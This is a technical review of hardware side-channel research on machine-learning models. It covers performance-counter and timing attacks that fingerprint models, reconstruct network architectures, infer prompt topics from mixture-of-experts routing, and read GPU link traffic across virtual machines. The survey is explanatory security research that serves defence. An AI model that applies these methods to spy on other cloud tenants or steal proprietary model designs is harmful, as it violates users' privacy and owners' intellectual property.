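Some models do a different amount of work depending on the input, so their counts can also reveal something about it. In *Shape and Substance*, Hadad and Guri (2026) studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on ordinary desktop processors. Their main example, LLaVA-NeXT, cuts an image into tiles that suit its shape and adds a smaller copy of the whole, making three pieces for a portrait image and five for a square one.

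On an Intel processor, the model took about 48 seconds for three pieces and 110 seconds for five. Anyone who can see how long the processor stays busy can therefore tell image shapes apart without counters. An older model that shrinks every image to the same square took nearly the same time for all shapes.

The counters also gave information about the content of images. Hadad and Guri counted misses in the last-level cache, the largest on the processor chip. For square images of identical size, the average was 16.9 billion misses for random noise, 17.6 billion for documents and 17.9 billion for images resembling X-rays, while running times differed by less than 3%. The researchers think dense detail makes the model work with more data at once.

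They then tested four classes of synthetic image: portrait "medical reports" and "chest X-rays", and square "encrypted data" and "technical schematics". A small decision tree correctly identified 84% of the images from the running time and the number of cache misses. Running time alone would have narrowed each image down to two classes, and guessing between them would be right about 50% of the time, so the rest of the accuracy came from the cache counter. The tree identified 93% of the X-rays but 73% of the reports and 67% of the schematics.

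The evidence for the cache signal is still thin. A script generated all the images, so nobody knows whether real X-rays and reports differ as neatly. On the Intel chip, which has a 30 MB cache, the gap didn't shrink when two more cores were busy. But the signal vanished on an AMD processor with a 64 MB cache, where noise and X-rays both caused 4.6 billion misses. Hadad and Guri also removed all restrictions on access to the counters while collecting data, although they argue that a common, more restrictive Linux setting would also work. Their spy program has no administrator rights but runs under the victim's user account. That is realistic for a malicious app on a workstation, but not for separate cloud customers, because they don't share an account.

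With text, such a leak is most likely in mixture-of-experts models, because the router chooses experts based on the words. The more tokens are queued for an expert, the more threads its kernel uses. In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) used NVIDIA's profiler to read thread counts on an A6000 workstation GPU and inferred how many tokens each expert had processed. The counts didn't show which token went to which expert. To recover most of that sequence of assignments, the researchers needed a second side channel, which exploits the GPU's cache of memory addresses.

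In *RouteScan*, Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked how much thread counts alone reveal about a prompt. They proposed the method as a safety check in which a provider passes the counts to an outside auditor who never sees the text. They tested four open mixture-of-experts models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, on two types of workstation GPU. For each harmful prompt, they wrote a harmless version by replacing the dangerous words and keeping the phrasing. Their classifier then had to tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones using each expert's share of the work while the model processed the prompt.

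Every test used a collection of prompts that the classifier had not seen in training. Given a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one, the classifier gave the harmful one the higher risk score at least 91% of the time. With a fixed cut-off, it labelled between 85% and 98% of prompts correctly, depending on the model, GPU and collection. That is impressive for data that contains no words, but about half the test prompts were harmful. In real traffic, where very few are, false alarms would far outnumber real cases at this accuracy.

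Lv and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the text of synthetic medical prompts from the same data. The reconstructions shared few words with the originals and contained none of the exact names, dates or other sensitive details. Broader facts leaked a little. When a classifier compared a cancer-related prompt with an unrelated one, it ranked the cancer-related prompt higher about 73% of the time. Counts per expert thus seem to reveal a prompt's rough topic but not its wording or specific details, at least with the attacks tried in this study.

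### What changes on a busy commercial service

Several of these signals depend on a program starting. The language models in *PAGE404* showed recognisable patterns while their programs opened a session on the GPU, and Patwari and colleagues' programs reloaded their weights for every run. A commercial server may load a model once and keep it in memory for weeks, so an observer who starts measuring after that would miss both signals.

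Operators that swap models in and out to follow demand reveal more to observers. Loading a model normally moves all its weights to the GPUs, about 140 GB in the 70-billion-weight example. Even slow monitoring would capture that total, because one-second averages still add up to the right volume. The total could rule out many candidates, though models of similar size would remain hard to tell apart.

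When the model is serving many users, batching mixes the activity of separate requests, and the read rate reveals little because it stays near the hardware's limit. Statistics such as the mean, slope and skew of the writes depend on demand as much as on the model, so the observer would need reference traces for each candidate at many levels of load. Batching also weakens the leak from mixture-of-experts models, because one kernel usually handles an expert's tokens from all the requests in the batch, and the thread count then reflects only the total across those requests. Lv and colleagues assumed that the provider can supply separate figures for each request.

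The list of candidates also grows. Twenty models, each at three levels of quantisation and on four versions of the serving software, make 240 combinations. Recording them would still take only a few hours at EZClone's pace, but some would look alike, because a heavily quantised large model reads no more data than a smaller one. If two models share a GPU or a link, the observer may also see only their combined traffic.

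A service that runs for weeks gives an observer far more data than a 48-second trace. An observer who is also a customer can send a series of long requests at chosen moments and look for matching rises in the counts. On a quiet server, this should reveal whether a particular service is running, even if the observer can't identify the model. Hundreds of other users would make those rises much harder to see.

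None of these studies tested an observer's memory-traffic counters against a language model that was serving many users at once. A convincing test would use a current data-centre GPU and production serving software, and would read the counters no more often than a real observer could. It would include models of similar size and several levels of quantisation. Most importantly, it would include models and other programs missing from the observer's list and report how often the classifier raised false alarms on them. The researchers would also need to repeat the test after a few weeks of updates to the serving software, since these can change the kernels, and therefore the fingerprint, even when the model stays the same.

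## Can counters show how a model's layers are connected?

Counters show only part of how a model's layers are connected. If each layer feeds only the next, the order of the layers gives the connections, and an observer with separate volume readings for each kernel can recover most of that order. In a network with branches, the volumes can show that a layer has two inputs, but usually not where the second one came from. Researchers who traced branches directly used memory addresses, which byte counts don't include.

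### Order, types, sizes and connections

An observer needs different evidence for the order of a network's layers, their types, their sizes and their connections.

| What the observer wants to know | What they need |
|---|---|
| Order of the layers | Separate readings for each kernel, and a way to tell which kernels belong to the same layer |
| Types | Each kernel's duration and volumes, plus knowledge of how designers usually arrange layers |
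| Sizes | Volumes that caching hasn't reduced much, plus the layer types |
| Connections in a chain | Only the order |
| Connections in a branched network | Memory addresses, or a guess based on sizes and common designs |

Even working out the order of the layers takes some effort. In the 2019 version of their study, Hu and colleagues say a typical network has between 65 and 1,500 kernels, so it isn't obvious where one layer ends and the next begins. An attacker with a probe on the PCIe bus can at least time each kernel, because the CPU and GPU exchange messages when it starts and finishes.

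An observer who sees only the total memory traffic has to infer the layer boundaries from it. *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* (2021) describes how to do this on a neural processing unit, a chip designed for neural networks. One classifier finds the layer boundaries in a trace of memory bandwidth over time, and another estimates each layer's dimensions from the part of the trace between two boundaries. The number of layers and their dimensions are nearly enough to describe a network whose layers form a single chain, but they don't show how any branches connect.

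### A skip connection in numbers

Suppose an observer has exact volumes for five consecutive layers of an image classifier and has worked out their types. Each layer runs as one kernel, and the network processes one image at a time using four-byte values.

| Step | Layer | Bytes read | Bytes written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2×2 pooling | 3,211,264 | 802,816 |
| 2 | 3×3 convolution | 950,272 | 802,816 |
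| 3 | Activation | 802,816 | 802,816 |
| 4 | 3×3 convolution | 950,272 | 802,816 |
| 5 | Addition | 1,605,632 | 802,816 |

The addition reads twice as much as it writes, so it must have two inputs of 802,816 bytes each. One is very probably the output of step 4, which no other layer has used yet. The other could come from step 1, 2 or 3, because all three wrote 802,816 bytes, and each choice gives a different network with the same counts. In ResNet, a family of image classifiers with many skip connections, the second input would come from step 1, but the observer would know that from the published design, not from the counters.

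The number of ways to connect the layers grows quickly with depth. Suppose the network continues with an activation, a convolution, another activation, another convolution and a second addition, all on grids of the same size. The second addition's other input has eight possible sources, so there are 3 × 8 = 24 ways to connect the two additions. A third group of the same kind has 13 possible sources and brings the total to 312, even if every other layer reads the output before it.

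Volumes do rule out some sources, because an addition can't combine grids of different sizes and most image classifiers shrink their grids at several points. ResNet-18 therefore has an extra convolution on the skip path wherever the grid shrinks. The observer sees this convolution and a normalisation just before the addition, with no activation in between, which is a fairly clear sign of a branch to anyone who knows the design.

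### How memory addresses link layers

An address trace lists where in memory each read and write went. In the example, steps 1, 2 and 3 write their outputs to different regions. If the addition later reads the region that step 1 wrote to, step 1 supplied the second input. Researchers call this dependency a read-after-write link.

The method works because an image classifier doesn't change its weights or input image while it runs, so the data it writes and later reads is mainly the results that layers pass to each other. A language model's key-value cache would be an exception. The observer needs only the addresses, so encrypting the data doesn't hide the connections. Because software often reuses memory when it no longer needs the contents, the observer has to match each read with the most recent write to the same address.

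Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018), in *Reverse engineering convolutional neural networks through side-channel information leaks*, used read-after-write links against a custom accelerator for image classifiers. Later papers call their method ReverseCNN. As Mohammadi and colleagues describe it, the attacker uses these links to find the boundaries between layers, then sorts the memory regions by use. Weights are only read, a layer's input is read at the start, and its output is mostly written. The size of each region limits the possible grid sizes, filter widths and step lengths. Finally, the attacker compares each layer's running time with the amount of arithmetic each candidate would need, and discards those that don't fit.

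For AlexNet, an older image classifier with five convolutional layers, 24 possible structures remained. Hua and colleagues trained networks with these structures, which classified between 46.5% and 58.8% of the validation images correctly. The original structure scored 57.3%, and three of the other candidates scored higher. An attacker who only wants a good design wouldn't need to know which candidate was the original.

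SqueezeNet, a more compact classifier, is a better test of connections. It repeats a module in which one convolution feeds two others, and three bypass paths connect modules that aren't next to each other. Both features produce read-after-write links between nonconsecutive layers. To detect the bypasses, Hua and colleagues had to assume that the accelerator runs each one as a separate addition and loads both inputs from memory. The layer sizes were less certain, because 329 combinations were valid, or nine if all the modules had the same structure.

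This approach depends on seeing nearly all the traffic. Hu and colleagues object that a GPU's caches hide some of it and that a GPU can run the same layer in many ways, so exact sizes are a poor starting point for working out the layers' types and connections. Their method, DeepSniffer, works out the sizes last.

### How DeepSniffer recovers the order of layers

DeepSniffer starts with five features for each kernel: its duration, its read volume, its write volume, the ratio of its read volume to its write volume, and the ratio of the previous kernel's write volume to this kernel's. Together, the two ratios can separate some layers that look alike on either ratio alone.

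| Layer | Reads ÷ writes | Previous kernel's writes ÷ this kernel's writes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 1 |
| Addition of two equal grids | 2 | 1 |
| Concatenation of two equal grids | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pooling that halves the grid | 2 | 2 |

A concatenation places two outputs side by side instead of adding them, so it writes as much as it reads, as an activation does. But the kernel before it writes only half of what the concatenation reads, which suggests that the other half came from elsewhere. These are ideal values, and caching or a layer with several kernels can change them.

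When addresses are available, DeepSniffer adds one more feature, the kernel dependency distance. This is the number of kernels between the current one and the most distant earlier kernel whose output it reads. In the skip-connection example, this distance would distinguish the three possible networks.

Many kernels still look alike, so Hu and colleagues treated the task like speech recognition, where the surrounding words can help identify an ambiguous sound. DeepSniffer uses an LSTM, a neural network that carries information along a sequence, to estimate the probability that each kernel belongs to each of seven layer types. A decoder then searches for the most probable sequence of layers and merges kernels that belong to the same layer. For example, a fully connected layer rarely follows a convolution directly, because two linear steps in a row achieve little, so the system predicts that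 order only when the evidence for it is strong.

To train it, Hu and colleagues generated 8,500 random networks with various mixtures of chains, additions and concatenations, and used 80% of them as training data. They measured accuracy with the layer error rate, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the predicted sequence, divided by the true number of layers. An error rate of 6% means six corrections per 100 layers.

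| Random networks | Error rate from durations and volumes | Error rate with addresses as well |
|---|---|---|
| Simple chains | 6% | 6% |
| With additions | 7% | 6% |
| With additions and concatenations | 12% | 10% |

Addresses made little difference to the predicted order, but context cut the error rate from 18% to 6.5% for simple chains and from 50% to 10.4% for complex networks.

Results on well-known networks were similar. DeepSniffer had an error rate of 2% on AlexNet and 1.7% on VGG-19, both chains, using only durations and volumes. With addresses, its error rate was 4% on ResNet-34 and 6.8% on the much deeper ResNet-152. Its mistakes in the ResNet-34 sequence were extra activation layers, and the convolutions and additions were correct. A missing addition would damage the reconstruction more, because it would remove a whole branch.

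The system also tolerated inaccurate readings fairly well. Random noise of up to 5% in the kernel features gave an average error rate of 8%, and noise of up to 30% gave 16%. But these tests kept the readings for different kernels separate, so they don't show what would happen if one reading covered dozens of kernels, as is usual in routine cloud monitoring.

Fusion is a harder problem because it changes the kernels themselves. If software fuses the convolution in step 4 of the skip-connection example with the addition, the combined kernel reads 1,753,088 bytes, exactly one grid more than the convolution would read alone. The counts still suggest a second input, but no kernel looks like an addition any more. According to *Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks*, earlier attacks fail on networks that a compiler has optimised with fusion. The paper proposes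 a method that first learns from GPU traces which operations the fused kernels contain, then uses the usual order of operations to predict the layers. The method is meant to recover the layer sequence, which would not show where a skip connection starts.

### From a sequence to a complete network

Hu and colleagues considered two kinds of attacker. One picks up electromagnetic emissions from the hardware and learns the durations and volumes. The other attaches a probe to the memory bus and also learns the addresses. DeepSniffer can reconstruct only simple chains from durations and volumes alone. To reconstruct networks with branches, it needs the address trace, which the second attacker gets through physical access to the machine.

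In the experiments, counters replaced only the probe's measurements of durations and volumes. A byte counter can't replace the address trace, so DeepSniffer's success on branched networks isn't evidence that someone with access only to counters could do the same.

DeepSniffer compares the addresses that each layer reads with those that every earlier layer wrote, and links two layers if any addresses match. If it finds no layer that reads the output of a layer in the middle of the network, it connects that layer to the next one in the sequence. A few matching addresses are enough to link two layers, so DeepSniffer doesn't need a complete trace.

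That tolerance matters because caches hide part of the traffic. On the K40, additions missed the cache more than 98% of the time and concatenations more than 50%. The GPU finished one branch before starting another, so earlier outputs had usually left the cache by the time a later layer needed them. If a larger cache still held the example's 0.8 MB grid, neither the counters nor a probe on the memory bus would register the addition's second read. With 32 images in a batch, the same grid is about 26 MB and much more likely to reach main memory.

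DeepSniffer estimates the sizes last. For most layer types, the grid sizes it inferred from activation layers were up to 98% accurate. It then looks for filters that fit the equation

output width = ⌊(input width + 2 × padding − filter width) ÷ stride⌋ + 1

where padding is the border added on each side, stride is the distance the filter moves at each step, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If the input and output are both 56 wide and the stride is 1, filters of width 1, 3 and 5 all fit, with padding of 0, 1 and 2. DeepSniffer picks at random from the combinations that fit, so the copy usually differs from the original in its details.

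### How useful the copy was to an attacker

Hu and colleagues tested whether an imperfect copy would still help an attacker fool the original. They altered images slightly to make ResNet-18 mistake them for a particular wrong category. The attacker couldn't look inside ResNet-18, so the researchers prepared the images on four substitute models and hoped the same changes would work on the target. They used 100 images from each of ten categories.

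| Substitute models | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Mixture of other architectures | 14.6% |
| VGG family | 18.1% |
| DenseNet family | 25.5% |
| Larger members of the ResNet family | 43% |
| Architectures that DeepSniffer recovered | 75.9% |

DeepSniffer raises the success rate of adversarial attacks from between 14.6% and 25.5% to 75.9%. But an attacker who knew only that the target was a ResNet would already reach 43%, and fingerprinting can often reveal the family without rebuilding any layers. If fingerprinting identified ResNet-18 exactly, the attacker could train that architecture. DeepSniffer's advantage is therefore greatest for a private design that doesn't match any known architecture.

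The four recovered architectures had different layer sizes from ResNet-18, so the attack evidently didn't need exact sizes. The experiment doesn't show how much the connections contributed, because the copies matched the original in layer order, connections and approximate sizes. To separate these effects, researchers would need to test copies with the right layers but the wrong connections.

### Counters on a time-sliced GPU

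A cloud customer normally has no probe or profiler that can measure another customer's kernels. *Leaky DNN* (2020), by Wei, Zhang and colleagues, addressed this harder case with a spy program that took turns with the victim on one GPU. According to Wang and Oswald, the programs ran in different virtual machines, and the spy used the way each switch between them affected performance counters. Switching creates extra work for the GPU, such as reloading data, and the amount depends on what the victim was doing.

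Wei and colleagues used these variations to recover the victim's sequence of layers and its hyperparameters (design choices such as a layer's dimensions). Their attack is closer to a cloud attack than DeepSniffer is because it requires no physical access. It is also the most direct evidence that a program can use counters to learn part of the unknown architecture of a model running on the same GPU.

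However, the spy's counts contain no addresses from the victim's memory. They can show what kind of layer ran and roughly how large it was, but the source of an addition's second input is still ambiguous, as in the worked example. To reconstruct a branched network, the spy would still have to combine the sequence of layers with assumptions about the network's design.

In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, Kim, Lim and colleagues later attacked time-sliced GPUs without using counters. Their program estimates how long the GPU spends on the victim between the program's own turns, and they used the pattern of these durations to recover deep-learning models. The attack worked on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. Durations are another clue to the layers' order and size but, like volumes, they don't identify the source of a layer's input.

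### Filling in branches without addresses

An observer who knows the layer sizes precisely can sometimes work out the branches by elimination. In *Cache Telepathy*, Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2018) timed accesses to a CPU cache that their program shared with a neural network, rather than reading counters. They used the timings to detect when the network called certain functions in a matrix multiplication library, and inferred the dimensions of the matrices from the pattern of calls.

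An attacker can use matrix dimensions to infer filter sizes and narrow down how layers are connected. Mohammadi and colleagues give the example of a convolution with 64 input channels whose filters form a 64×576 matrix. Each filter has 576 ÷ 64 = 9 weights per channel, so it must be 3×3. The dimensions of successive layers must also be compatible, which limits where a skip connection can begin and end. The method reduced the number of possible architectures from about 6 × 10⁴⁶ to 512 for ResNet-50, and from 5.4 × 10¹² to 16 for VGG-16, which has no skip connections.

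The ResNet-50 result shows that addresses aren't always needed, at least when a network has a regular design. But GPU counters rarely give such precise sizes. Yan and colleagues relied on the CPU library to turn layers into matrix multiplications, whereas a GPU may compute a convolution by several other methods with different volumes.

Recognising the entire model is often easier than rebuilding it. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues predicted an architecture in one step, and all its connections can then be read from the published design. In a separate attack, they used a malicious version of PyTorch to expose the victim's architecture through PyTorch's own profiler. This avoids most of the uncertainty of hardware measurements, but the attacker must first get the victim to run the altered software.

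All these shortcuts work best on conventional networks. Among the well-known networks that Hu and colleagues tested, DeepSniffer had its highest error rate, 14.4%, on NASNet, whose complicated connections came from an automated search. The owner of an unusual design may have the most to lose from a leak, but that design will also be the hardest to guess from volume counts alone.

### Why connections matter less in language models

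Modern language models are transformers, which are long stacks of nearly identical blocks. A typical block has an attention part and a feed-forward part, with a skip connection around each. This basic pattern is public, so an observer who recognises a transformer already knows most of its connections. Its width (how many numbers it carries for each token), its depth (how many blocks it has) and the arrangement of any experts are more likely to be secret.

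The skip connections are also almost undetectable while the model generates text. In a classic design with a width of 8,192 and 16-bit values, each block has about 12 × 8,192² weights, which take up 1.6 GB. For one conversation, the addition in a skip connection reads two vectors of 16,384 bytes each, together about 0.002% of the size of the block's weights. That is far smaller than the 0.28% measurement error that Panigrahy and colleagues found in their counters, and the vectors would normally stay in the cache.

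Some designers feed the same input to the attention and feed-forward parts in parallel instead of running one after the other. This changes the connections but can leave the weights exactly the same, so the model would read almost the same amount of data during generation. The difference should be easier to see while the model processes a prompt, because with 4,000 tokens one addition handles about 131 MB of input. But an observer would need a separate reading for the addition kernel, and serving software often fuses the addition with the normalisation that follows.

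Width and depth leave a much larger trace. With a reading for each kernel, an observer can count the repeated blocks and calculate the width from the size of the weight matrices. A total for the whole decoding step is more ambiguous because, in the classic design, 80 blocks with a width of 8,192 have as many weights as 20 blocks with a width of 16,384 (about 64 billion).

The key-value cache can separate these two models. If every attention head has its own keys and values, the cache grows by 2 × depth × width numbers per token. Let *W* be the number of weights and *C* the number of values that each token adds to the cache:

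*W* = 12 × depth × width²
*C* = 2 × depth × width
width = *W* ÷ 6*C*

For the 80-block model, *C* is 1,310,720, and the formula gives the correct width of 8,192. The 20-block model adds half as much to its cache, so the formula gives 16,384. An observer who knows the token rate and the number format could estimate both quantities from the reads per step and how those reads increase as the conversation gets longer.

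This calculation fails badly if the model's design differs from the one assumed. Many models share keys and values among several heads to save memory. If eight heads share each set, *C* is eight times smaller, and the formula gives a width of 65,536 and a depth of 1.25 blocks. An observer would at least see from the impossible depth that something was wrong, but would have to guess how many heads share a set, because the two totals aren't enough to determine it.

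In some networks, the connections used depend on the input. Mixture-of-experts models are one example, and other designs skip layers or stop early when an answer seems easy. The route a particular input takes may be private even when the full set of possible connections is public.

*MICRO25 GateBleed Presentation* (2026) lists several such designs as targets for a timing attack on recent Intel processors. These processors have a matrix multiplication unit that powers down when idle, which causes a delay when a program next uses it. If the network uses the unit only for certain experts or layers, the delays can reveal which route the input took. The attack uses a clock instead of performance counters, but the thread counts in *MoEcho* and *RouteScan* show that counters can reveal similar information about experts. But those counts came from individual kernels, and total memory traffic on a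 busy server doesn't show which experts the model used.

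## What leaks between GPUs and between virtual machines in a cloud?

GPUs that run a model together exchange data over links, and the amount of traffic depends on the model and how busy it is. In *NVBleed*, Zhang and colleagues used timing and NVLink's counters to tell 18 programs apart, ten of them small neural networks. They also detected activity from a separate virtual machine on Google's cloud. They didn't test a large language model, but the arithmetic suggests that an observer who could read the link traffic could learn more about such a model from it than from memory traffic.

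### Why models send data between GPUs

A large model often doesn't fit on one GPU. *The Life of a Token* (2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of language models, calculates that 100 billion 16-bit weights take up 200 GB, and that training usually needs four to ten times that much memory. Operators therefore divide the work among several GPUs, and the traffic between the GPUs depends on how they divide it.

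One way to split a model across two GPUs is to put the first half of the layers on one and the second half on the other. For each token, the first GPU sends its result over the link as a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. With a width of 8,192 and 16-bit numbers, that is 8,192 × 2 = 16,384 bytes, or 64 NVLink packets of 256 bytes. The volume is proportional to the width times the number of tokens and doesn't depend on how many layers each GPU holds.

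Operators can also split every layer, so that each GPU holds part of each weight matrix. The GPUs then have to add up their partial results twice per layer for every token, as *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026) explains. Xu, Kandadi Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference*, give a formula for this traffic. With *t* GPUs, each one sends about

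(2 × layers + 1) × width × bytes per number × 2(*t* − 1)/*t*

bytes per token, plus a smaller amount for choosing the next token. For two GPUs and 80 layers of width 8,192, this comes to 161 × 16,384 bytes, or about 2.6 MB.

In training, each GPU often holds a complete copy of the model and works on different examples. Before each update, the GPUs combine their gradients, the corrections they have calculated for the weights. Each weight has one gradient value, so the amount of data they exchange reflects the size of the whole model.

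| How the operator divides the work | What crosses the link | Volume for a 70-billion-weight model on two GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| By layers | One vector per token | 16 KB per token |
| Within layers | Partial results, twice per layer | 2.6 MB per token |
| Full copies, in training | Gradients | 140 GB per update |

Splitting a model within layers creates far more traffic between GPUs than splitting it by layers, but interactive services have a good reason to do it because it can shorten response times. Xu and colleagues ran a model with 3 billion weights on four H100 GPUs in one server. A short request took 0.21 seconds with the model split within layers and 1.36 seconds with it split by layers. If a model fits on one GPU, an operator can instead run independent copies, which exchange almost nothing while they answer requests, so link counters would reveal very little.

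### What link traffic could reveal about a language model

Link traffic should be a much better measure of demand than memory reads, which stay near the hardware's limit even with one user. If a model split by layers serves 32 conversations at once, each GPU still reads its weights once per step, but the link carries 32 vectors instead of one. An observer who knows that each token adds 16,384 bytes can divide the link's bytes per second by that figure to get the service's tokens per second, whatever the batch size.

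The traffic of a single request is even more informative. Xu and colleagues recorded Llama-3.1-8B with each layer split between GPUs, using a 128-token prompt and a 128-token answer. Each exchange between the GPUs carried 1,048,576 bytes while the model processed the prompt and 8,192 bytes during decoding. The first figure is 128 times the second, which gives the length of the prompt. Each decoding step had 65 exchanges, two for each of the model's 32 layers and one for turning tokens into vectors. An observer who could see every exchange would therefore learn the model's width and depth as well as the lengths of the prompt and the answer.

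Ordinary monitoring doesn't provide that much detail. In Xu and colleagues' fastest decoding runs, the 3-billion-weight model took 0.86 milliseconds per token and made 57 exchanges for each one, or one exchange every 15 microseconds. A reading at DCGM's shortest interval of 100 milliseconds would cover more than a hundred tokens. That is enough to measure demand, but it merges the exchanges that show the number of layers.

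Even so, the average volume sent between GPUs per token could distinguish two models that look the same from their memory reads. The model with 80 blocks of width 8,192 and the one with 20 blocks of width 16,384 read the same volume of weights per step, but if the operator splits them by layers, the narrower model sends 16,384 bytes per token and the wider one sends 32,768.

But this only works if the observer knows the serving software. Xu and colleagues found that vLLM, a widely used serving program, sent two vectors per token between GPUs instead of one. The narrower model would then also send 32,768 bytes, and the observer couldn't distinguish it from the wider model on software that sends one vector. Xu and colleagues describe the two vectors as keys and values. That seems unlikely, because each had 4,096 numbers, the full width of Llama-3.1-8B, while a layer of that model produces only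 1,024 keys and 1,024 values per token. The second vector is more likely the running sum that the skip connections carry.

The volume of data sent also depends on the routine that adds up partial results. The formula for splitting within layers assumes an efficient method in which each of eight GPUs sends 1.75 times the vector's size in data. If each GPU instead sends its whole vector to the other seven, which can be faster for small messages, the volume is four times as large. Xu and colleagues switched off vLLM's own routine to get consistent patterns, so a production server may produce different volumes.

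The direction of traffic between two GPUs is a clue to how the operator has divided the model. If the model is split by layers, nearly all the data flows from the first GPU to the second while the model answers requests. During training, the second GPU also sends gradients back, so traffic is about equal in both directions. If the model is split within layers, traffic is roughly equal in both directions whether the model is training or answering requests.

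### How NVBleed measured the traffic

When one GPU copies data to another over NVLink, the sender's transmit count and the recipient's receive count go up. Zhang and colleagues used these counts to work out which GPUs were communicating and how NVLink arranges data into packets.

Ordinary users could read both the "total" counters, which included the victim's traffic, and the "user" counters, which covered only the spy program's own. In principle, the spy program can subtract the user count from the total to get everyone else's traffic, or send nothing and read the total.

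The spy program also got information by timing its own transfers over the link, which slow down when the victim is using it. *Beyond the Bridge* (2025) describes a similar attack that also needs no special permissions. As a measure of how clear the signal was, it reports that two cooperating programs on different GPUs communicated at 33,000 bits per second by deliberately congesting the link. A program that can send data over a link can therefore detect traffic on it very quickly, even without counters.

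Zhang and colleagues then tested whether these signals could identify a program. Ten of their 18 programs trained neural networks on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, and the rest were high-performance computing applications. They recorded 50 traces of each program on two, four and eight GPUs, using a local server with P100 GPUs and a Google cloud machine with eight V100s. They trained classifiers on the traces, much as in the single-GPU fingerprinting experiments, first with timing alone and then with both timing and counters.

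| Setup | Best F1 score, timing alone | Best F1 score, timing and counters |
|---|---|---|
| Two cloud GPUs | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| Eight GPUs | 73.4% | 85.4% |

Random guessing among 18 programs would be right about 6% of the time, so both signals clearly carry a lot of information.

### How much the counters added

On two GPUs, the counters added almost nothing. With 18 programs and 50 traces each, one percentage point corresponds to at most nine traces, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With the counters blocked, the observer would still have reached an F1 score of nearly 97%.

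On eight GPUs, the counters closed almost half the gap to a perfect score. This is probably because the victim's traffic was spread over more links, so it slowed the observer's transfers less on each one. Counters add up every byte, including traffic that may be too small to cause a measurable delay.

Counters would probably matter more for a language model than they did for the two-GPU programs. If the 70-billion-weight model is split within layers across two GPUs and generates 50 tokens per second for one user, it sends about 132 MB per second in each direction. That is roughly 0.5% of the 25 GB per second that a single NVLink connection on a V100 can carry each way. If the model were split by layers instead, it would send less than 1 MB per second. The observer's transfers would rarely collide with such light traffic, but the total counters would record all of it. With hundreds of users,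 the traffic would be heavy enough for timing to work better too.

The experiment is only weak evidence about commercial AI services. It was a closed-world test, and the networks were small and still being trained. GPUs that train copies of a model exchange gradients after every batch, which produces regular bursts of traffic whose size depends on the number of weights, whereas a server answering requests produces traffic whenever users send prompts. Telling a digit classifier from a physics simulation is also easier than telling apart two language models of similar size.

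### Leakage between virtual machines

Zhang and colleagues could attack only through the counters between virtual machines on Google's cloud. The timing attack no longer worked because isolation kept the observer from congesting the NVLink connection between the observer's GPU and the victim's.

The observer tried to identify which 3D character the victim was rendering in Blender. The F1 score was above 88%, compared with 91.6% for the same kind of attack without the virtual machine boundary. Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat this test with AI models. A model split over several GPUs also produces regular link traffic, so a similar leak is plausible, but the Blender result doesn't show how accurately an observer could identify a model.

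NVIDIA's driver can restrict the counters to administrators, which works well when several users share one operating system that somebody else manages. In a rented virtual machine, however, the customer is the administrator and can usually choose the driver and its settings. A victim can block the counters in their own virtual machine, but this doesn't stop a neighbour from leaving them open in theirs. To protect customers from each other, the provider has to enforce the block somewhere customers can't change it, such as in the hypervisor, the GPU's firmware or a network switch.

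An attacker also needs to get onto the same server as the victim. Researchers have shown ways to do this in commercial clouds, according to *PAGE404*, but reaching a particular company's service takes effort. Watching whichever customers happen to share the attacker's server is much easier.

### Two virtual machines on one GPU

*Side Channel Attacks in Computation Offloading Systems with GPU Virtualization* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2019) studied two virtual machines that shared a single GPU. The GPU was built into an Intel processor, and Intel's software divided it into two virtual GPUs. The virtual machines took turns on the hardware, and the virtualisation software already prevented both from reading the performance counters.

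The observer instead timed a small program that repeatedly picked a random number from an array in GPU memory, squared it and wrote it back. The busier the victim was, the longer each repetition took. Liu and colleagues recorded 1,000 sequences of 1,000 timings for each victim program, calculated more than 1,200 statistics for each sequence and kept the 400 most useful.

The best classifiers told an idle desktop, a 4K video and a computer game apart with an F1 score of 0.95. In a separate test with five image-recognition models (AlexNet, VGG-16 and three versions of GoogLeNet), a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier both identified every test run correctly, but another classifier scored only 0.50.

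This study is the clearest evidence here that removing the counters doesn't remove the leak when two customers share a GPU's memory and arithmetic units. But it covers only five models, and the heaviest of them slowed the small GPU noticeably. On a data-centre GPU with thousands of active threads, one victim would probably cause a smaller relative slowdown. Liu and colleagues also shared the whole GPU between two customers by time-slicing, which a provider can avoid by renting out whole GPUs.

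### Separate GPUs with no link between them

Customers with separate GPUs and no NVLink may still share the server's main memory. Song and colleagues' timing attack could estimate the length of a language model's answers, and the leak arose at the memory controller. They tested this on a server with two processors, each with its own controller. The observer's reads normally took 845 nanoseconds. They took 336 nanoseconds longer when the victim used the same controller, but differed by only 0.3 nanoseconds when the victim used the other one.

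The delays gave the observer an inaccurate measure of the victim's traffic. Only writes from the victim's GPU to main memory had a strong effect, and the effect depended on how many separate memory pages they went to. At 4 GB per second, writes caused almost no delay when they kept reusing a small area of memory, but were easy to detect when they were spread over a large one.

A byte counter reveals more than timing does. Song and colleagues read one on the victim's GPU while it ran a model with 14 billion weights, some of which it had to fetch from main memory. The counter showed about 58 GB per second of weights arriving over PCIe and 6 GB per second going back. An outside observer could detect only the smaller flow through timing, while a provider that collects PCIe counts would see both.

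Requests that came a second or less apart looked to the observer like one long answer. With two requests running at once, the attack detected only two periods of activity in a series of 60 requests. Song and colleagues showed that the leak crosses boundaries between processes, containers (isolated environments that share an operating system) and user accounts, but they didn't test it between virtual machines.

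### Does newer hardware still leak?

The link that leaked on Google's cloud joined two GPUs directly. In newer eight-GPU servers, every GPU instead connects to NVSwitch chips, which pass data between the GPUs. NVIDIA's *Fabric Manager* guide describes this design for servers with A100, H100 and B200 GPUs. An H100 has 18 links spread over four switches.

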